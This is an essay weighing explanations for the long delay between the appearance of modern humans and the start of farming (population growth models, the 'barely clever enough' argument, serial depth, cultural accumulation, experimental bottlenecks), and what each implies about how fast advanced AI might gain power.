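By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The foragers of mainland Australia came next, then the Tasmanians, who had a smaller set of tools. Nobody was left on Flinders Island, the smallest of the regions. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

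Kremer also used his equation to predict population densities. He chose the value of c that correctly predicted the Old World's density, then applied it to the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | fitted to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

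The model correctly predicts similar densities for Australia and Tasmania, although Australia is more than 100 times larger. This is expected early in hyperbolic growth, when growth is slow and even a large difference in size has had little time to matter. But the model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region and starting with 10 million people worldwide raises the prediction to about 0.2, which is still too low.

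Five regions are too few to show that size was the cause. They also differed in climate, how long people had lived there and which wild plants and animals people could domesticate. Any of these differences could explain why people farmed in Mexico but not in Australia. The odds of 1 in 24 make pure coincidence unlikely but don't rule out these explanations. Flinders Island adds little evidence, because a very small population can die out through bad luck without losing any skills, and researchers still dispute how many skills the Tasmanians lost.

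One of Kremer's supporting examples also looks weak. He describes the early inhabitants of Japan, another region cut off by the sea, as very primitive, but they had villages and pottery early on.

The comparison still counts against the idea that technology improves with time alone, since people in every region had the same 11,500 years. It is weaker evidence about the delay, because nearly all of the separation came after the ice age. Before that, the Old World was always the largest region, but nobody farmed there either.

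### Does the model explain the delay?

Kremer's model explains how a long, slow start could happen without any change in people's minds. But it mostly describes the length of the delay, about 290,000 years, without explaining it, because the value of c comes from the population history itself. Someone who knew only how inventive early humans were could not use the model to predict when farming would begin. The model also can't explain why c rose so sharply afterwards.

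Accelerating growth would become a better explanation if researchers could estimate c without using population growth, for example by counting how often new techniques appeared and lasted in groups of known size. Archaeologists have counted the steps needed to make stone tools, but they have no reliable figures for how many people shared each technique.

Better population estimates for the ice age would also help decide between the models. If the population rose from 1 million to 4 million, Kremer's model predicts that its growth rate also quadrupled. Hanson's model predicts a constant rate, and Garfinkel's view suggests irregular rises and falls driven largely by climate. DNA is a poor way to check this because, as a commenter under Garfinkel's post points out, genetic estimates can fall while the number of people rises. Hanson's figure for 2 million BCE has the same weakness.

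Counts of radiocarbon dates are more promising, because archaeologists can follow each region separately. Most of the graphs Garfinkel examined show a short, steep rise, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming, followed by level or falling numbers. That pattern looks more like Hanson's model than Kremer's. But Christiano doubts that the method works when people change how they live. Farmers who settle in one place may leave more remains for archaeologists to find than the same number of foragers, so part of the apparent rise could come from settling down rather than from population growth.

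## How do those who expect steep returns to intelligence explain the delay?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the essay *Superintelligence*, attributes human dominance to human brains and calls brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. The delay makes this hard to accept as it stands. On Kremer's figures, the population grew about 4,000 times faster in 1960 than it did on average before farming, though brains had changed little for most of that time, so something other than brain power must have determined the rate of growth. Bostrom could answer that cleverer people would have gone faster at every stage, which models of accelerating growth allow, but he would still have to explain why such capable beings started so slowly.

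### Barely clever enough for civilisation

In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it. The full argument usually goes like this:

1. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, in small steps.
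2. Starting a civilisation takes some minimum level of intelligence.
3. A species that passes the minimum builds a civilisation soon afterwards, by evolutionary standards.
4. So when civilisation begins, the species is still close to the minimum.

On this view, minds barely intelligent enough to achieve ecological dominance should be expected to start slowly, and their slow start is weak evidence about how quickly much more intelligent minds would progress.

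Kremer's model gives a way to check whether being near a minimum would really cause a slow start. If people lose knowledge as well as gain it, there is a level of inventiveness at which discoveries only just replace losses. Below that level, a population of a given size never takes off. Let d be the share lost each year, and e the fraction by which the species exceeds the minimum at the start. The wait is then:

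wait = (1/d) × ln((1 + e)/e)

The table uses a loss of 0.0003 percent a year, the same as in the earlier example of forgetting.

| Inventiveness above the minimum | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,540,000 |
| 10% | 800,000 |
| 50% | 366,000 |
| 100% | 231,000 |

So a species that is barely inventive enough could start very slowly. But a long wait weakens step 3, because evolution has more time to raise the species above the minimum before civilisation begins.

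How much this matters depends on how fast brains were improving. Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy* cites an estimate by the biologist E. O. Wilson that brains grew by a tablespoonful, roughly 1 percent of a modern brain, every 100,000 years between about 2 million and 250,000 years ago. Collins's figures for the last million years imply about 3 percent every 100,000 years. Even at that faster rate, brains would have grown by only about 10 percent in 300,000 years. If size is any guide to ability, humans could have waited that long and still been fairly close to the minimum.

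The minimum intelligence required varies with conditions, though. In the model, doubling the population halves the inventiveness needed, and a more favorable climate or better wild crops would presumably lower the requirement too.

### Did people pass the minimum long before farming?

Farming began separately in at least seven regions within about 7,000 years. Some of these populations had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so it is very unlikely that they all evolved the intelligence needed for farming at about the same time. More probably, their common ancestors already had it, and the end of the ice age allowed their descendants to use it. If so, people were intelligent enough to build civilisations long before they did.

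Defenders of the argument can accept all this. They reply that ice ages come and go faster than evolution changes brains. The last ice age lasted about 103,000 years, while the evolution of humans from apes took millions of years. At the rates above, brains would have grown by only 1 to 3 percent during that ice age.

Some evolution is faster than that. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a standard formula for how long a useful new mutation takes to spread through a whole population, if it spreads at all:

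generations = 2 ln(N)/s

A mutation whose carriers leave 3 percent more offspring takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Four such mutations could have spread one after another during the last ice age, and others could have spread alongside them. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage would have needed about 219,000 years, which is longer than the ice age lasted.

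The previous warm period is a bigger problem, because people who were already clever enough could have started farming then. Defenders can say that people were still just short of the intelligence needed, and that another 100,000 years of gradual evolution took them past it. This fits the late rounding of the braincase but not the early date for modern brain size.

People from all living populations can learn to farm, read and do mathematics. This also counts against a late improvement in the brain, because those populations had probably begun to separate before it would have happened. Small populations and a lack of knowledge about plants are a simpler explanation for the absence of farming than a change in the brain.

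Bostrom's claim that humans are not far above the minimum is therefore plausible. The idea that the delay ended because humans became clever enough has much less support.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also takes a low view of human intelligence. The supplement's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* points out that a handful of humans started naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, despite being "not that smart". A superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks, should find this easier. It could use the factories, computers and laboratories that humans have already built, and its numbers could grow as much in minutes as a human population grows in centuries.

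The human example is a good reason to think that a superintelligence could build a civilisation of its own. It is weaker evidence about speed, because humans took hundreds of thousands of years to build theirs. The case for a much faster rise has to rest on the AI's better starting point or greater intelligence, and we can't tell from the human example how much time either would save.

### Measuring the delay against evolution

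Another reply is that the delay only looks long because people compare it with a human lifetime. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a Spectator review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a parable that makes this point. Each species has a god, and the gods compete to make their species dominant. Two million years ago, an obscure ape god announces that he has already won, although it will take "a few more moves". The other gods are baffled, because they have weapons such as smallpox and scorpion venom. Ball finds the book's parables shallow and complains that it doesn't explain how anyone would get from today's AI to one that could kill everybody, or why safeguards would have to fail.

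If each step in this process takes hundreds of thousands of years, the whole delay lasts only one or two steps. The delay of 288,000 years is about 4 percent of the roughly 7 million years since humans and chimpanzees split, and the time since farming began is less than 0.2 percent.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the evolutionary record to examine whether brains became harder to improve. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though the usual estimate is three. He sees no sign that each improvement took much longer than the one before, and concludes that a steady effort to improve minds can keep producing gains.

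He also argues that if he were wrong, and each advance had been much harder than the last, other animals should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, might have developed a simple language before our ancestors had full grammar. Instead, humans are far ahead of all other species.

This is a useful test, but the result is less clear than he suggests. Neanderthals, who also had large brains and complex tools, survived until about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and the next cleverest animal is wide partly because every species in between has died out, and humans probably contributed to those extinctions.

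Luck could also make the evolution of intelligence look easier than it was, since nobody is around to notice the planets where it failed. Yudkowsky answers with an example in which lockpickers have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes longer than that. Nearly all fail, and the few who succeed are so lucky that they will have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a hundred. By the same reasoning, any extremely unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread fairly evenly across the history of life.

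If there were five such steps in 4 billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than 5 million years is only about 0.6 percent. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was probably not one of them, so this stretch of evolution seems to have been fairly easy.

That supports Yudkowsky's view of how hard it is to improve a brain, but it doesn't show how quickly a better brain brings power. The delay also isn't negligible by evolutionary standards, since 288,000 years is long enough for 13 mutations, each with a 3 percent advantage, to spread one after another.

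It is also unclear how to convert evolutionary time into the years and decades that matter for AI. One way is to assume that the delay would take up the same share of AI's history as it did of human history. The table shows how long the delay would then be, given that AI research has existed as a field for about 70 years.

| Starting point | Years ago | Delay as a share | Same share of 70 years |
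|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | 96% | 67 years |
| Split from chimpanzees | 7 million | 4% | 3 years |
| Spread of complex animals | 550 million | 0.05% | 13 days |
| Origin of life | 3.8 billion | 0.008% | 2 days |

The answer ranges from two days to 67 years depending on the starting point, and the history of evolution gives no basis for choosing one. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about other people's forecasts, arguing that when everyone picks a different "obvious" comparison, they are probably trying to extrapolate across too large a gap.

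He has a different reason for expecting AI to improve quickly. Humans could use farming, science and computers to support more people and make more discoveries, but not to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use what it learned to improve its own thinking, then use the better thinking to improve itself again. If he is right, forecasts based on human history should underestimate how fast AI can advance. But we can't use the delay to test this, because no one in prehistory could redesign a brain.

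### Discoveries that must come in order

Yudkowsky's other explanation for slow progress is that many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed someone else to have discovered electricity first. He calls the number of steps that must happen in sequence "serial depth". On this account, the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because there has been time for a long series of discoveries.

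Human thought is also slow. A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in a row, however many billions of neurons are working at once. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule.

Yudkowsky compares this with a computer. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain about a trillion (10¹²) statements. A processor from 2013 can perform about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) steps in a day, so it would perform a trillion steps in about 15 minutes.

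But a processor step might only multiply two numbers, while a person making a statement has to understand the previous one, remember relevant facts and choose words. At 100 neural steps a second, a brain can perform up to 500 steps in a row during each five-second statement. The processor would need about five days to perform as many steps as a brain could in 150,000 years.

Even that overrates the processor. At each of those steps, a brain can use many of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A single processor handling every synapse in turn would take about a day to complete one neural step.

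| What one processor step stands for | Time to match 150,000 years |
|---|---|
| One spoken statement | 15 minutes |
| One neural step | 5 days |
| The activity of one synapse | over a trillion years |

The last figure is the total amount of work, which many processors could share. It still shows why counting processor steps isn't enough to tell how fast an AI would think, because that depends on how many steps each thought needs and how many the machine can do at once. Yudkowsky himself notes that a multiplication is a very simple event, and he expects better methods of thinking to matter more than faster hardware.

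Slow thinking is also a poor explanation for the delay. Paige and Perreault's counts suggest that the most complex stone tools gained about one manufacturing step every 50,000 years. People talking continuously for that long would make more than 300 billion statements, far more than they would need to work out one more way of shaping a stone. If people had thought ten times faster but lost just as much knowledge between generations, their tools might not have improved much sooner.

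The order of discoveries explains the delay better than the speed of thought does. Smiths probably depended on potters, for example. But a long chain of discoveries takes a long time only if each one is slow, and people may have been held up by lost skills, having few neighbours to learn from, or the time it took to try things out.

Yudkowsky's evidence that time matters more than numbers comes mostly from recent science. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He also cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, took 62 moves to beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' discussions, which makes the match much weaker evidence.

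He gives two explanations for why extra scientists seem to help so little. Science may consist of long chains of discoveries that have to be made in order, in which case running more copies of an AI wouldn't speed it up much either. Or people may work together badly, because they have to explain everything in words and spend years training each newcomer. He thinks the second explanation is more likely. It would leave AI with much more room to go faster, but it would also make serial depth less important as an explanation for slow human progress.

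### Could these replies fit a delay of any length?

A much longer delay would contradict the argument that humans were barely clever enough for civilisation. If brains had kept improving for several million years after people became capable of civilisation, and nobody had yet built one, humans would by then be far above the minimum. But the argument fits a delay of 20,000 years about as well as one of 300,000, so the actual length of the delay does little to support it.

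Genetics could provide a better test. The argument would gain support if important genetic changes affecting the brain spread between 115,000 and 60,000 years ago, after the previous warm period and before the main migration out of Africa. Ancient DNA from Africa would help most, but DNA decays quickly in hot places. Researchers would also have to show that the changes made people better at thinking, which is difficult even with living people.

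Comparing the delay with the time intelligence took to evolve rules out much less. Against 7 million years, a delay of 10,000 years is short, but so is one of 500,000. By this measure power followed intelligence quickly, but the same would be true if humans had started farming 200,000 years earlier or were still hunting and gathering 200,000 years from now.

The serial depth explanation makes the clearest predictions. If progress depended only on completing steps in order, larger populations would not advance faster, and regions with the same amount of time would reach a similar level. The acceleration of population growth and Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by rising seas count against both predictions. A more moderate version, in which both time and population size matter, fits the evidence better, but it would also fit many other histories unless someone can say in advance how many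 steps there were and how long each should have taken.

Yudkowsky objects to the theory that humans gained most of their power from a one-time improvement in communication, partly because growth records can hardly confirm or refute it. His own explanations have the same weakness, since the records cover only one species that built a civilisation, and its brain stayed roughly the same throughout.

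## Does the delay show that culture, not individual intelligence, gives power?

Like Vinding, several writers think that people owe their power mainly to culture rather than to better brains. David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than greater intelligence.

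Chapman's date is too late, because the extinctions in Australia began about 50,000 years ago and chimpanzees have never had a comparable effect on any continent. But the people who reached Australia also depended on techniques they had learned from each other, so an earlier date doesn't count against culture as the explanation.

### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of objections to the view that AI threatens humanity's survival, Katja Grace compares Alice, an imagined Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can easily get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his, rather than his own. Bob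 doesn't have to understand what he inherits, just as a factory owner can benefit from the thinking of the people who built the factory without knowing what they knew.

Bob's society also coordinates much better. Alice might occasionally attend a big meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging.

Alice and Bob differ mainly in the culture they were born into. Grace also looks at people who share a culture but differ in intelligence, and finds that geniuses today live much like everyone else. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2 percent, earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are apparently slightly more intelligent than average.

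She infers that someone twice as clever as anyone else could buy more of the technology that everyone shares, but would not have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. If it took three years, that was 300,000 person-years of work, so one person working at twice the usual rate would have needed 150,000 years.

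This is a good argument that a single clever mind can't replace a society, but it shows less about the value of intelligence. Earnings measure what clever people gain for themselves, not what others may gain from their ideas. If a genius invents a better water pump, her neighbours get more water too, so comparing her life with theirs won't show how much the invention was worth. Differences in intelligence among living people are also small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees. Many of the 100,000 workers built and ran factories instead of designing bombs, so the total doesn't show how much thinking the project needed.

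Grace accepts that a large group of AI systems could achieve far more than a single system, and guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and absorbing knowledge.

### Are tools part of human ability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Grace by counting tools as part of human ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, not because of human biology, and that better tools, including AI, therefore make people more capable. Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?* similarly attributes the gap between ancient and modern people to larger populations, more connections and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

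Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's abilities from its power. They think many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. The writer Scott Alexander objects that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded them for making the most accurate forecasts possible, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are not suggesting a savanna-dweller who travelled to the present could predict elections. In their view, people forecast well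 because of their training, data and tools.

The time traveller is a good example of what culture adds, but the traveller has much the same brain as a modern forecaster, so the comparison can't show what a better brain could do with the same training and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that some uncertainty about the future is unavoidable, and that expert teams with fairly simple software already come close to the best possible forecasts. If they are right, extra intelligence adds little to forecasting, but that wouldn't show that it adds little to inventing things.

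### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposes a mechanism by which culture made humans powerful. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in an AI's abilities, like the jump in human abilities relative to those of other animals.

An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies. In Pope's account, only its genes carry information to the next generation, and genes change slowly. Humans found a way around this by teaching some of what they had learned to their children. He illustrates the difference with a rough calculation:

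1. Suppose a brain makes two small changes a second as it learns, and a generation lasts 20 years. Each person's brain then makes about 1.26 billion changes per generation.
2. Evolution makes only one round of changes per generation.
3. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what a person learns, it saves about 126,000 changes per generation.

Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He assumes that one change in a brain is worth at least as much as one round of evolution, which nobody has measured.

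The delay is a problem for the estimate that culture evolves 100,000 times faster than genes. At that rate, culture should have achieved as much in the roughly 300,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed as genes could in 30 billion. Yet the most complex stone tools gained only about one manufacturing step every 50,000 years.

The delay probably occurred because most of what people passed on was not new. Parents who teach their children to recognise 500 plants preserve a great deal of knowledge, but if they learned the same 500 from their own parents, the group knows no more than before. Small groups also lost some of what earlier generations had discovered.

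Pope's mechanism can therefore explain why human progress was able to become so fast, but not when it did.

Pope thinks humans took off because culture provided a one-time fix for a problem in evolution, which had been wasting almost everything that brains learned. His main conclusion is that AI training has no equivalent problem to fix, because it doesn't waste learning in the same way. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again.

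Developers train each new model from scratch, which wastes some earlier work. Pope replies that each leading model uses much more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest. Even if 100 earlier models had each used as much computation as the newest, reusing all of it would give about a hundredfold gain, far less than 100,000-fold.

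Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own data. But he thinks these processes would differ from the human take-off, and that human evolution is no guide to how fast they would go.

### Did culture save more knowledge or start something new?

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, replies that humans were not the first animals to pass on what they learn. Many animals learn from their parents, and some inherit changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two of the brain areas studied. Kulveit asks why only humans became dominant if passing on learning was so valuable and so many species could do it.

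Pope answers that other animals already pass on as much as their methods allow, so each generation starts with the same fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide. Human culture can carry more and more, so each generation can start further ahead than the last. Kulveit doubts that other animals have reached such a limit, and thinks it more likely that the drawbacks of copying more would have outweighed the benefits.

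Pope's answer describes well how people today differ from other animals, but it fits much of the delay less well. For long periods, people in Africa don't seem to have built on earlier advances. Their culture could pass on much more knowledge than a chimpanzee's, but that knowledge often stayed at about the same level, as he says it does in other animals.

Kulveit suspects that culture did more than preserve knowledge. Ideas and customs could spread from brain to brain, and useful ones could outlive the people who held them. This amounted to a second kind of evolution, much faster than biological evolution, and it led to the discovery of fire, symbolic language and trade. These discoveries may have mattered more than the amount of information people passed on.

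He imagines a world in which a human ancestor can cast a spell by exactly repeating a 128-bit message, about as much information as 16 characters of ordinary text. The spell gives a 50 percent advantage in survival and reproduction. Our ancestors could have been able to copy such a message for a very long time without knowing it. Once someone found the message, life would have changed suddenly. Language could have had a similar effect, just as a modem lets an old telephone line carry far more information without any change to the wire.

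The archaeological record doesn't show an obvious moment when this happened. Language was probably in place by about 135,000 years ago, so if it was the crucial discovery, its effects on technology took a very long time to build up. This makes a sudden take-off from a single discovery less likely, but it doesn't show that Pope's explanation is right.

Pope argues that if we understand why humans took off and the cause is absent from AI development, the human case is no evidence about how fast AI will improve. Kulveit's main reply is that we don't understand the cause well enough to rule out a similar jump in AI. He also points out that GPT-4, a leading AI model in 2023, didn't carry what it learned in one conversation into the next, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. This weakens Pope's claim that AI had no similar loss of learning left to fix.

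Kulveit is right that the human case can't rule out a jump, but for the same reason it is poor evidence that one will happen.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's work on culture to AI, approaches the same puzzle by comparing humans with other animals. Crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes are on very different branches of the tree of life but seem to have reached similar limits of intelligence. Humans appear to have gone far beyond those limits, and the essay raises the question of whether they really did. If culture accounts for most of the apparent difference, individual humans may be less exceptional than their achievements suggest.

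### Could the human gain happen only once?

Yudkowsky works through the case for culture in his 2013 paper as a series of objections and replies. Humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, which could explain much of the gap between the species and leave less for individual intelligence to explain. And if learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that a species can cross only once, a more intelligent mind couldn't expect to repeat the gain.

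His first reply is that brains and communication depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes the related point that print, markets and other ways of sharing knowledge work only because individual people can observe the world, form new ideas about it and revise them.

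The second reply is that humans may be only just past the threshold, perhaps 1 percent of the way beyond it rather than 99 percent, because people share knowledge slowly and lose much of it in the process. Yudkowsky imagines, by contrast, thousands of copies of Einstein who could share complete skills perfectly.

But the first 1 percent could have brought most of the gain. In a simple version of his example, a group's useful knowledge depends on its number of members times the share of their knowledge they pass on.

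| Group | Members | Share passed on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated thinkers | 100 million | 0% | 0 |
| A few people who share a little | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Many people who share a little | 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| A few minds that share everything | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

A thousand people who share a little do better than 100 million isolated thinkers. But a thousand minds that share everything do much worse than 100 million people who share a little, and it would take a million such minds to match them. So being better at sharing doesn't guarantee an advantage over humanity, because the number of minds matters too. All the minds in the table are also equally able, so it leaves out differences in individual intelligence, which the argument is about.

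Yudkowsky then asks why the printing press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, if speech was the one great threshold. The question is fair, but printing is a weak example, because China had printed books centuries before Europe but had no industrial revolution soon afterwards. Printing may have helped a great deal, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself.

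Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't, such as the number 37. Yudkowsky also considers whether there is a threshold at the human level beyond which a mind can understand anything, so that greater intelligence would bring speed but no new kinds of thought. He finds this unlikely, because some people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a computer program that simulated von Neumann and still not understand linear algebra.

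He concludes that humans probably did cross some important thresholds, but that it would be strange if such a young species had already crossed them all. This is a good reason to doubt that the human level is the highest possible, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gains are or whether they would come from intelligence. His copies of Einstein would get much of their advantage from sharing knowledge perfectly, as someone who credits culture would expect.

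### Dividing the credit

Brains and culture probably multiply each other's effects, because a library helps a clever person more than a less clever one. If they do, the credit can't be divided as it is in Yudkowsky's comparison to an investment portfolio. In a portfolio, the contributions add together, so the more of a 20 percent gain that came from shares, the less can have come from bonds.

Suppose, for illustration, that better brains multiply a species' power by 3 and accumulated knowledge multiplies it by 1,000.

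| | Little accumulated knowledge | A lot of accumulated knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-like brain | 1 | 1,000 |
| Human brain | 3 | 3,000 |

If the better brain comes first, power rises from 1 to 3, and then from 3 to 3,000 as knowledge builds up. The brain seems responsible for less than 0.1 percent of the total increase. If the knowledge somehow came first, power would rise from 1 to 1,000, and then from 1,000 to 3,000 with the better brain. The brain would then seem responsible for two-thirds of the increase, even though it triples power in both cases and only the order is different.

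Because large brains came before most knowledge in human history, culture looks responsible for nearly all human power, and it would look that way even if brains were very important. Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees makes the brain more important still, because if apes could not use most human knowledge, their power in the top right of the table would be far below 1,000.

The delay is therefore good evidence that people needed accumulated knowledge to become powerful, but not that intelligence contributed little.

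The growth of the human brain is also evidence that intelligence was useful long before farming. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues that if extra thinking had brought little benefit, more efficient brains would have evolved to be smaller, saving energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to several times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra brainpower must have helped them survive or have more children.

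Individual intelligence may have helped mainly by letting people learn from each other. Someone with a larger brain could remember more plants, copy more complicated tools and keep track of more people worth copying. In that case, intelligence and culture are not really competing explanations, because people used much of their intelligence to acquire culture.

### What would separate the two explanations?

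Asking whether intelligence gives power makes sense only if intelligence means something like the ability to learn and solve problems, which can be measured separately from power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* warns that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leads to calling Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under that definition, intelligence brings power automatically, and the delay would mean only that early humans weren't intelligent.

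The test then has to vary intelligence while keeping knowledge, tools and population size the same. Prehistory offers few such comparisons. Neanderthals had large brains and complex tools, but they differed from modern humans in many ways at once, and nobody can test how well they reasoned. Grace's comparison of people within one society comes closer, but measuring how much clever people's discoveries benefit everyone would be more informative than measuring how much the discoverers earn.

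AI models may offer a better comparison, because researchers can give models of different ability the same documents, tools and time. They can also give one copy of a model a full library and another copy almost nothing. If more able models do much better with the same resources, that would support the view that returns to intelligence are steep. If a weaker model with a good library regularly beats a stronger one without it, and differences in ability matter little when both have the library, that would support the view that power comes mainly from culture.

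The choice of tasks would matter a lot. A mathematics problem mostly tests what a mind can work out on its own, so it would tend to favour intelligence. Designing a working factory or running a business, like most human achievements, also depends on practical knowledge, other people's cooperation and access to equipment.

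## Was thinking or testing the slow step?

Much practical knowledge comes only from trying things out, which takes time however clever people are. If early humans rose slowly because they had to wait for results, greater intelligence might not have helped them much. They would have faced an experimental bottleneck, where progress is limited by how fast people can test things rather than how fast they can think. An AI could face the same limit if, for example, it had to wait for seeds to grow.

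### Making manioc safe to eat

Bitter manioc, or cassava, is the standard example of a food that people could not have made safe by reasoning alone. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

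A woman who wanted to save time might only boil the manioc roots. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, so the shortcut would seem to work. Years later, her family could develop swollen necks, nerve damage or paralysed legs, and they would have little reason to blame the manioc.

*Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh cassava roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* reports that fresh bitter varieties often contain 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and that traditional fermentation removes more than 90 percent of it. If boiling removes half, roots at the low end of that range would contain 50 milligrams per kilogram, five times the international limit for cassava flour.

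The harm can also be hard to see. In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a diet of bitter cassava causes konzo, a sudden paralysis of the legs. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes impaired thinking even in children there who don't have konzo.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Olivier Morin think Henrich makes the technique sound more mysterious than it is. For *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the final two-day wait affects the taste. She said it makes the bread more like sourdough and improves its texture, and that people prefer it that way. The wait also takes no effort. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it.

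If people judged the food by taste, they could test it in days instead of years, and the food that tasted better happened to be safer. That would make the discovery much easier to explain, but people would still have made it by trying things rather than by working out the chemistry.

A modern chemist can measure the cyanide in a root within a day. Because chemists know what to look for, they can use this test in place of one that took years, so the time an experiment takes isn't fixed. But they needed a great many earlier experiments to learn what to look for.

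### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships to look for a sea route through the Arctic. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe his expedition in *The cultural niche* as the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set off on foot, and all died.

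The Netsilik had lived on and around that island for almost a thousand years. They made layered clothing from caribou skins, burned seal fat in stone lamps and speared seals at their breathing holes. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to dress, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his crew.

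In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath tell a similar story about Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61. On the way back they ran out of supplies beside a creek where local people had plenty of fish and bread. The explorers couldn't work out how to catch the fish, but they learned that the bread came from nardoo, a water fern, and made their own. Although they seemed to be eating enough, they grew weaker and died.

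The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. The local Yandruwandha people prepared the plant in a way that removed the enzyme. They later took in John King, the only one of the four men on the crossing to survive. Nobody had discovered vitamins in 1861, so Burke and Wills could not have reasoned their way to the cause of their illness.

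These cases show how valuable it is to inherit the results of other people's trials. They are weaker evidence of how long a capable group would need to repeat those trials, because starving men are badly placed to experiment. Franklin also had more than 120 men to feed, far more people than in a Netsilik hunting camp.

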